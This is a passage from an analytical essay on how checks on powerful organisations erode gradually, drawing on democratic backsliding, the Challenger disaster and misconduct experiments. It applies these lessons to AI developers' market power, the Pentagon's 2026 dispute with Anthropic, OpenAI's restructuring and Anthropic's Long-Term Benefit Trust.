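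Other changes would prevent this result. If even the worst emergencies were fairly mild, the court might stop granting authority once the executive had enough to deal with them. It might also grant authority only for the duration of an emergency, as the Roman Republic did when it appointed dictators for about six months at a time. That arrangement lasted for centuries before Sulla abused it and Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life. Real courts can also overrule their past decisions, although Howell and colleagues think American courts hardly ever withdraw authority they have recognised in a president.

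### Voters and other obstacles

The model mostly leaves out voters, who could in principle punish a leader for weakening the courts. Americans generally tell pollsters that they value democracy, but Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, suspected that such answers overstate their commitment, since expressing support requires no sacrifice. The researchers asked a nationally representative sample of about 1,700 Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates who differed in party, policies and background. Some candidates, selected at random, also took an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party or ignoring rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

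Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 per cent of their votes on average. When the two candidates differed in party and policy as real opponents usually do, the loss fell to about 3.5 per cent, and a candidate in a safe seat could lose that many votes and still win easily. Strong partisans and people with extreme policy views were less willing to punish a candidate they otherwise liked. Svolik says in a Yale University press release, *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), that if so few voters punish undemocratic candidates in one of the world's oldest democracies, nobody should be surprised that voters failed to stop aspiring autocrats in Turkey, Hungary or Venezuela.

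The experiment did not test gradual change, because participants saw each violation on its own and plainly stated. Real voters see a violation after years of smaller ones, and hear politicians deny that it is a violation. Evidence about the effect of gradual change comes from comparisons between countries. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021) examines sixteen cases and identifies three causes: polarisation, the ruler's control of the legislature, and incremental abuses, which divide and disorient the opposition. All three tend to occur together, so it is hard to say how much damage gradual change does by itself.

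*Democracy in Trouble* pairs countries where elected leaders dismantled democracy with similar countries where they tried and failed. The leaders who failed used much the same tactics but made serious mistakes, including policy blunders that cost them their positions. This is only partly reassuring, since it suggests that opponents needed luck. They also needed enough of the old system left to take advantage of that luck.

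Bermeo similarly argues that gradual decline has an advantage, because it leaves some institutions able to correct the others. Her example in late 2015 was Venezuela, where the opposition had just won two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. Within two years, however, a supreme court and a new constituent assembly loyal to the government had taken over most of the legislature's powers, so the government could manage without the legislators even though an election could still replace them.

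### Rules that change while their text stays the same

Leaders can sometimes weaken a rule without amending it. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) distinguishes replacing a rule outright from three processes that can leave its wording intact.

In layering, people add new rules beside the old ones. A government that is afraid to abolish a popular state pension might subsidise private pensions until better-off voters no longer care what happens to the state pension. In drift, the rule stays the same while circumstances change. The US Congress raised the federal minimum wage to $7.25 an hour in 2009 and then left it unchanged, and by 2025 inflation had cut what it could buy by about a third. In conversion, people use an existing rule for a new purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 to restrain business monopolies, but within twenty years courts were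 using it against trade unions.

Which process occurs depends partly on how easily a rule's defenders can block changes and how much discretion the rule gives the people who apply it. Mahoney and Thelen expect layering where defenders are strong and the rule is strict, drift where defenders are strong but enforcement is loose, and conversion where defenders are weak and the rule is open to interpretation.

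Suppose a company's rules say that the board must review every new model at its quarterly meeting. If the company goes from one new model a year to one a week, the directors will have minutes instead of hours to review each one. If managers create a separate approval route for "updates", few models may reach the board. Or managers might keep the meeting but use it mainly to settle launch dates. In each case, the board's written duty would be unchanged.

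Drift can also strengthen a check. A rule that requires board approval for any project costing more than $100 million will cover more projects as the company's spending grows. An outsider would have to look at what the board reviewed, and how thoroughly, to know whether the check had become stronger or weaker.

### The Challenger disaster

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) traces how engineers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had come to accept damage to these rings.

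After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a ring that sealed one of the booster joints, although the design did not allow for any damage. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, noted that a second ring sat behind it, and judged the risk acceptable. More damage appeared on later flights, some of it worse. Each time, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people in an organisation come to treat as normal something that their own original standards would have ruled out.

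Vaughan found that NASA managers had mostly followed the agency's procedures in good faith, rather than knowingly gambling with the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule, as many people had assumed. Pressure to launch mattered largely because it shaped what everybody regarded as ordinary engineering. Information that might have alarmed people also became scattered between offices. The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation.

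The safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 38 per cent.

Vaughan's account is limited because she chose a case that ended in disaster, and nobody knows how many organisations accept similar anomalies and come to no harm. Not everyone at Thiokol had grown used to the damage, either. Roger Boisjoly, one of its engineers, warned his managers in writing six months before the launch that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The company's managers had this information and still overruled the people who understood it best.

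### Experiments on gradual wrongdoing

Psychologists have tested whether people accept misconduct more readily when it grows slowly. In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked volunteers to act as auditors, approving or rejecting other people's estimates of the money in jars of pennies. The estimators earned more for higher estimates, and the auditors also gained by approving them. Some auditors saw the estimates rise gradually, while others saw them jump. Those who saw the gradual rise approved more of the inflated estimates.

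Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, studied people's own cheating. Participants solved problems over three rounds and reported their own scores, so they could lie. One group could earn 25 cents a problem at first and $2.50 by the third round. Another could earn nothing until the third round, when it could also earn $2.50 a problem. In a summary for *Harvard Business Review*, Gino, Ordóñez and Welsh reported that about 60 per cent of the first group cheated in the last round, compared with about 30 per cent of the second. People who had cheated for small sums seemed to have found justifications they could reuse for larger ones.

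Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in four experiments with 813 participants in total, reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*. Participants played a game in which they could offer bribes. More of them chose severe corruption when they could do so immediately than when they had to work up to it through minor corruption. One possible reason is that a single large offence requires people to overcome their conscience only once.

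There are also doubts about Gino's work. In 2023 the research blog Data Colada published evidence of data manipulation in four papers she had co-written. A Harvard investigation held her responsible for research misconduct, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data. She is not an author of the 2015 paper. The 2009 paper on auditors is not one of the four, and nobody has made a finding against it, but that does not show that its data are sound. It would be unwise to rely on it without an independent replication, which is unfortunate because it is the experiment that most resembles a board watching its managers. Welsh and Köbis studied people's own misconduct, and they disagree about whether gradualness makes it worse.

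### Are companies like countries?

In several ways a company's leaders are much weaker than a head of government. They have no army or police, and courts they did not appoint can order them to stop. They can lobby to change company law but cannot repeal it, whereas Orbán's party could rewrite the constitution that was supposed to restrain it. Unhappy employees can move to a rival far more easily than citizens can emigrate. A company that becomes reckless may also lose customers to competitors, if the customers find out and are able to switch.

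In other ways, companies face fewer obstacles than governments. Hungary's government had to publish its new constitution and put it to a vote, so the Venice Commission could read it and the opposition could object. A company can often change an internal policy at a private meeting and announce only the result, or nothing. It has no opposition party whose job is to find fault. The public doesn't vote on its leadership, and most of the shareholders who do vote invested to make money.

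Some of these findings apply to AI developers better than others. Vaughan's apply most directly, because she studied engineers and managers under commercial and political pressure, some of them at a private company. But these people were getting used to a technical risk, and her findings alone do not show that directors get used to losing control in the same way.

The model by Howell and colleagues fits a company only where a decision is hard to reverse. With a board in place of the court and a competitor's sudden advance in place of the war, we might then expect directors in a fast-moving industry to keep granting managers more freedom. A board can usually withdraw a permission at its next meeting, so the model usually doesn't fit. It does fit when the board sells voting shares to outside investors or signs a long contract that depends on the new arrangement.

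Graham and Svolik's result is harder to apply to AI developers. Customers choose a product much as voters choose a candidate, accepting features they dislike to get the ones they want. They may know even less about the company's board than voters know about a candidate's respect for the courts. But customers have no party loyalty to overcome, and one large customer can do more damage by leaving than a single voter can. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is larger.

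The lesson from Hungary may be the easiest to apply. If none of a company's competitors has a nonprofit with a veto or a binding promise to halt training, someone comparing them could conclude that a company that gives these up has merely become normal. The Venice Commission faced the same difficulty with the right to challenge laws in Hungary.

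## How much power do AI developers have now?

AI developers can have several kinds of power, though they can't rewrite a constitution. A company has economic power if it has money and customers, and technical power if it has better models or more computing capacity than its rivals. It has political power if governments rely on its systems, and informational power if it knows things about its models that customers and regulators cannot find out. These don't always go together. For example, a company may have huge revenue even though several rivals sell comparable models.

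The AI industry can also be powerful even when no single developer is. If one developer refuses to supply a government, the government can buy from another, but it would have no advanced AI to buy if every developer refused.

### Revenue, users and spending

Figures for this industry go out of date within months. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, cites expected revenue of more than $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025 and over 900 million users for its chatbot, ChatGPT. By September 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year, according to unnamed sources in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Anthropic's was running at more than $65 billion a year at the end of July, according to one unnamed source in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). All these figures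 are unaudited. Annualised figures also usually multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in any year.

A developer with large revenue can still depend on investors. Goldstein and Salib note that the leading developers were running at a significant loss in early 2026, probably because they were investing so much in research and growth. A company that needs new money every year has to satisfy its investors, so they can act as an external check. But they may also use their influence to remove other checks, just as the invented company's investors removed the nonprofit's control.

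The largest spenders are older technology companies. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the *Financial Times* compiled, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is roughly ten times OpenAI's reported annual revenue, though not all of the planned spending was for AI.

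### The lead over rivals

Goldstein and Salib count four companies that could plausibly have claimed to have the world's best model at some point in the previous two to three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The leading model has kept changing since. The research firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests of ability into one index. On 7 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first place on that index with 53 points, and by the end of the month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led alone with 58.

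Other companies are not far behind. Some, including China's DeepSeek, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Goldstein and Salib say these models consistently match what the best models could do about six months earlier. In September the Chinese company Xiaomi said its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index.

This is good evidence against a lasting single leader, but much weaker evidence against a lasting group of leaders. If the same four companies keep overtaking one another, none dominates, but outsiders still have only four companies to deal with at the frontier. Rankings mostly cover released models, so they understate the lead of a company that keeps its best model to itself. How much a six-month lag matters also depends on the capability. Six months is a short time to charge high prices, but it may be plenty of time to exploit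 software flaws that no other model can find.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would divide it into Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has features of such a market. Training a model is expensive, but answering a question with it is cheap, so the average cost falls as the developer adds customers. More customers also supply more data, which improves the model and attracts more customers.

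Goldstein and Salib reply that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. In their rough figures, a developer spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering users' questions, and earns over $10 billion. If two firms each trained a model and served half of those users, their combined costs would be $7 billion instead of $6 billion, which the revenue would easily cover. The market would still meet the condition for a natural monopoly, since one firm could serve it for less than two, but the extra $1 billion is too little to drive either firm out. If training cost $5 billion and answering questions cost $1 billion, two firms would spend $11 billion between them, and at least one would probably fail.

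A lot depends on what counts as a fixed cost. A developer also has to pay for research and failed experiments, however few customers it has. If these costs raised the fixed cost from $1 billion to $4 billion, one firm could serve the market for $9 billion, while two would need $13 billion. Revenue and spending have both grown greatly since Goldstein and Salib chose their figures, and outsiders can't tell which scenario is more realistic without audited accounts.

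Goldstein and Salib's argument from imitation is stronger. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much better one for just over $5 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure left out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib accept this but point out that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too.

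They also doubt that user data still matters much. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that succeeded. Engineers write these problems, so a developer with few users can produce them as well as one with many. User data could become important again if models have to learn trades such as electrical work by directing people in real buildings.

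All of this concerns the market for models. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips, cloud computing and the advantages of owning several stages of production, which are central to the opposing case. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that models that look like alternatives may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. A company that also owns office software or an operating system can put its own model in front of users who never chose it. The article explains how control of these stages could give a company power, but offers no measurements of its own to show how much. Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than models. They don't predict whether this concentration will last, because Google and others are now challenging the dominant chip maker, Nvidia.

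The two positions are compatible, because developers can compete fiercely while depending on suppliers that face little competition. If so, the rankings understate the power of Google, which has its own chips, data centres and popular products, and overstate that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which need other companies' chips and data centres.

Even in a competitive market, an AI company could decide how a large share of the world's work is done. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies have automated about 6 per cent of all economic activity. Each has revenue of $10 trillion, but competition holds its profits to about 1 per cent of that and prevents it from overcharging customers. Goldstein and Salib still describe the companies as "immensely powerful".

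### Governments as customers

The American government's relationship with Anthropic shows how political dependence can develop. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon began using a dedicated version, Claude Gov, in March 2025, and that July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Defence contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

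The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's reported annualised revenue in July 2026. Anthropic could afford to lose that money, but it stood to lose more if the government could turn its other customers against it.

### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

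On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

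Anthropic refused. On the 27th, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business, and formally designated the company a risk a few days later. But the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government could replace Anthropic, but apparently needed time to do so.

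Hegseth's remark about other vendors illustrates the difference between one company's power and the industry's. He could threaten Anthropic because its competitors would sell to him. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, compel a company to drop them, or do without their models.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, six months after the ban. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a chance to respond first, and had exceeded the Secretary's authority. Officials produced their written justification, a four-page memorandum,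 after two of the three measures had been taken. Lin also found that Hegseth's threat to declare Anthropic essential was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract after the ban. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law. It was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war, and weighed this against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but held that the second law did not require Anthropic to have a bad motive. Anthropic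 trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would block others the military needed.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but this ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

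### What developers know about their models

The dispute also showed how little a customer can learn about a model by examining it. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not assess Claude as it would a piece of hardware, according to International Business Times' *Judge Rules Pentagon Illegally Punished AI Firm Anthropic in Retaliation*. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and what went wrong in testing, while the Pentagon largely has to rely on what Anthropic tells it. There is no figure comparable to revenue for measuring this advantage.

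Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude or technically enforce its usage policy there, so the two disputed restrictions were only promises in a contract. The government originally claimed that Anthropic had secret access to its models after delivery, but later dropped the claim. Developers also do not fully understand their models, which can behave in ways their trainers did not intend.

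A government may reasonably refuse to rely on a model it can't inspect, but that concern applies to every developer's models. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so officials who wanted to exclude one of them could make a similar argument.

### The export controls of June 2026

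The government restricted Anthropic again in June, this time with export controls on its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, officials said the models' potential to bypass their security restrictions endangered national security. A few weeks later, Anthropic and the administration agreed on guardrails, and the government lifted the controls.

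Both episodes show that the government can still constrain a leading developer. It cut Anthropic off from much of the company's federal business within days, and later restricted the company's best models until Anthropic accepted conditions. Neither action stopped Anthropic from training new models or using them internally, so the episodes are better evidence that a government can limit a developer's sales than that it could halt dangerous research.

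The June controls were closer to the kind of check an informed outsider might want. Officials gave a reason that concerned the models themselves and lifted the controls once they had agreed on a remedy. To judge whether the controls made anyone safer, an outsider would need to know what the guardrails were and whether officials would have demanded them from a competitor with a similar model.

The February ban is harder to defend. An outsider could accept that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights, and that the Pentagon should buy from a supplier that agrees. That would justify ending the contract, but not forbidding a contractor to use Claude in work unrelated to the military.

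The ban may also have weakened another check. Anthropic's two restrictions limited what the government could do with AI, and the government punished the company for keeping them. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the September ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but its competitors can see that it was punished for refusing. If officials use their powers mainly against companies that criticise them, a developer can protect itself by staying on good terms with them, even if its models are dangerous.

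## How has legal control of OpenAI and Anthropic changed?

Governments could act as a check on OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies have also tried to restrain themselves by giving people with no financial stake some power to overrule those who have one. OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge of its business, and Anthropic created a trust that elects directors. Control of each company has since changed as it has raised very large sums of money.

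### OpenAI's changes from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI's leaders gave a reason for every step, and most of the reasons involved the cost of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

| Date | Step | Stated reason | Effect on checks | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Founders create a nonprofit | Research should not depend on making a profit | Added a board with no shareholders to please, under the supervision of state attorneys general | Not easily, because a charity's assets must keep serving its purpose |
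| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes a charter | To set principles for building AGI | Added a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI | Yes, the board can rewrite it |
| March 2019 | Nonprofit creates a "capped-profit" company | Computing and staff would cost billions | Kept the nonprofit in control, but gave investors and staff a stake in growth | Only by buying them out |
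| 2019–2023 | Microsoft invests | Money and computing power | Gave Microsoft no vote, but made OpenAI depend on it | Gradually, by finding other suppliers |
| November 2023 | Board dismisses Sam Altman, then takes him back | First his lack of candour, then the survival of the company | Left the board's powers intact, but three of the four directors who had used them departed | Yes in law, since the board can still dismiss him |
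| December 2024 | OpenAI plans to end nonprofit control | Investors wanted ordinary shares | Would have removed the nonprofit's power over the business | OpenAI dropped the plan |
| May 2025 | OpenAI keeps nonprofit control | Talks with civic leaders and two attorneys general | Preserved the check | Yes, but the attorneys general could object |
| October 2025 | Company becomes a public benefit corporation | To raise money by selling ordinary shares | Ended the profit caps, but added conditions on safety | The caps, hardly; the conditions, with the attorneys general's agreement |

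### The nonprofit and its company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit. A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody could sell OpenAI or demand a dividend from it. The founders announced that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors pledged $1 billion but, by OpenAI's count, gave only about $130 million. By 2019, OpenAI's leaders had concluded they would need billions.

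They created a company that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to staff, but limited what those stakes could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. If a $10 million investment came to be worth $5 billion, for example, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $4 billion.

The nonprofit's board still controlled the company. Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission. An informed outsider could easily have accepted this arrangement in 2019, because it gave OpenAI access to capital and left the main check, the board's control, almost unchanged on paper.

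It also created a group of people who would lose money if the board used its power to slow the company down. Many employees now held stakes. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and reportedly about $13 billion in total by 2023, supplied most of OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to use its technology. The licence did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. The board could therefore, in theory, deny Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, access to OpenAI's most valuable product.

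### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. They gave no examples of Altman's lack of candor. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information and misinformed the board about safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

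Investors had no legal means of reversing the decision. But on 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory, and OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. About 500 had signed when the letter became public, and more than 700 of roughly 770 eventually did, including Sutskever.

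The employees may have signed for several reasons, and the signatures alone don't show which mattered most. Many admired Altman and were angry that the board would not explain itself. Many also expected to sell shares soon, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would probably have collapsed if Altman had left for good.

Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the episode for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board the same month.

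The crisis did not change the nonprofit's legal powers. Any later board could dismiss Altman by the same vote, but its members would know that most of the staff might leave, and that the company would lose its value if they did. This makes the power to dismiss him a weak check on anything short of a disaster.

The staff were themselves acting as an internal check, and someone who thought the dismissal was a mistake could say that they corrected it. But their threat was credible largely because Microsoft, which had no vote at OpenAI, could give them jobs, computing power and a licence to the technology they had been working on. Microsoft could offer these because of the agreements it had made with OpenAI since 2019. A claim that one decision led to another needs a specific mechanism like this, but the mechanism does not prove the claim, since loyal employees might have followed Altman to another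 company.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. On 27 December, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would give up control in return for shares and spend its wealth on charity in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's leaders argued, probably correctly, that people investing this much money wanted conventional shares.

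In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. The board refused, but the offer made it harder to argue that the nonprofit's control was worth much less than that. In March, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, which it could cut to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

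On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It credited conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the public, and they could have sued to block the transaction. Unlike most critics of gradual change, they could intervene before the change took effect, while OpenAI was working to a deadline.

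OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft received about 27 per cent. SFist reported months of tense negotiation with California's attorney general and valued the foundation's stake at $130 billion at the time. The restructuring also removed the limits on investors' profits.

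The attorneys general attached conditions before agreeing not to object:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- When the directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can require changes, and can stop the company from releasing a model.
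- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The conditions make the new structure stronger in some respects than the one it replaced. Before October 2025, no outside official had a right to advance notice, and OpenAI's leaders could have abolished the safety committee. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have been supervising themselves. The main exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI agreed to have at least two foundation directors without seats on the company's board within a year. The structure's strength also depends heavily on which decisions the directors class as safety questions. A decision to build data centres faster than planned could look purely commercial, although it would determine how soon more dangerous models arrive.

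Compared with the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit kept almost everything that mattered, but compared with 2019, it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps, and the directors it controls must now balance the mission against shareholders' interests on most questions. The December plan may have made the final version seem more moderate than if OpenAI had proposed it first. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases in which an external check stopped a developer from removing an internal one, the nonprofit's control.

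### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found and finance OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, arguing that they had unlawfully turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He demanded up to $134 billion and the removal of both men, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

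On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that Elon Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to SFist, one part of the case remained open, on whether OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law in raising money. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders broke any promise to its donors.

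OpenAI had also defended itself on the merits, arguing that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Its lawyers produced evidence that he had agreed in 2018 that OpenAI would probably need a for-profit arm to attract major investors. The Decoder reports that they also told the jury he had proposed a for-profit structure himself, provided he controlled it. If that is right, it weakens Musk's claim that he was deceived, but it is less relevant to whether the public lost something, because a donor's consent does not release a charity from its purpose.

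#### When does the clock start?

A limitation period is the time a claimant has to file a lawsuit. It usually starts when the claimant suffers the harm, or when they learn or should have learned about it. That date is clear after a car crash, but it isn't obvious when the harm comes from a series of small changes.

A donor who has three years to sue a charity may never have a good time to do it. For example, the charity might create a company in 2019, the company might sell a large stake to an investor in 2021, and the charity might give up its veto in 2024. If the donor sues in 2020, the charity can reply that it still controls the company and he has lost nothing. If he waits until 2024, it can reply that he has known about the company for five years. Each reply could be correct when the charity makes it.

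Musk made a similar argument when he testified that suspecting somebody might steal your car "is not the same as someone stealing it". OpenAI persuaded the jury that he had known enough to act sooner. Courts generally give people more time to sue if they could not have discovered what was happening, so a developer that announces each change will often be safe from lawsuits earlier than one that hides its changes. That is a reasonable reward for openness, but it also means that the law is least helpful against gradual changes that everybody could see.

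In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), California's supreme court described two ways to apply the time limit for suing over a repeated wrong. A court can sometimes treat the series as a single wrong and start the time limit at the last act. Or it can apply a separate time limit to each act, so that the claimant can sue over the recent acts but not the old ones. Aryeh, who leased a copier, complained that Canon kept charging him for test copies. He had first noticed the problem years before he sued, and the court applied a separate time limit to each charge.

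Giving each act its own limitations period suits overcharging, where every bill does about the same damage. It works less well when each decision builds on the one before, because a court that can consider only the last step has to judge it against the situation the earlier steps created. This is the outdated-baseline problem in reverse. For example, the donor's charity had little left to lose by 2024, so the final step might look harmless.

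Deadlines are still useful because memories fade, and investors who have put billions of dollars into a company need to know that a court will not undo its structure ten years later. California's law also gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, much longer than most private claimants get. So the deadline blocked Musk, but the attorney general could still defend OpenAI's original purpose. That defence then depended more heavily on two elected officials, who had already agreed not to object to the new structure.

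Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this one. If Musk won the appeal, the usual result would be another trial. By the time it ended, OpenAI's investors would have held their new shares for years, making it even harder for a court to restore the old structure.

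### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up Anthropic the next year as a public benefit corporation, so they never had a nonprofit to restructure. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's first charter committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Both phrases are so broad that a judge would struggle to find a decision that clearly violated them. The company therefore needed someone with no financial stake in the outcome to interpret its purpose.

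In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Only the trust holds Anthropic's Class T shares, which let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors, as described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on 26 October for its planned stock-market listing, directors elected by the trust will make up a majority of the board. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* puts the number at four of seven seats.

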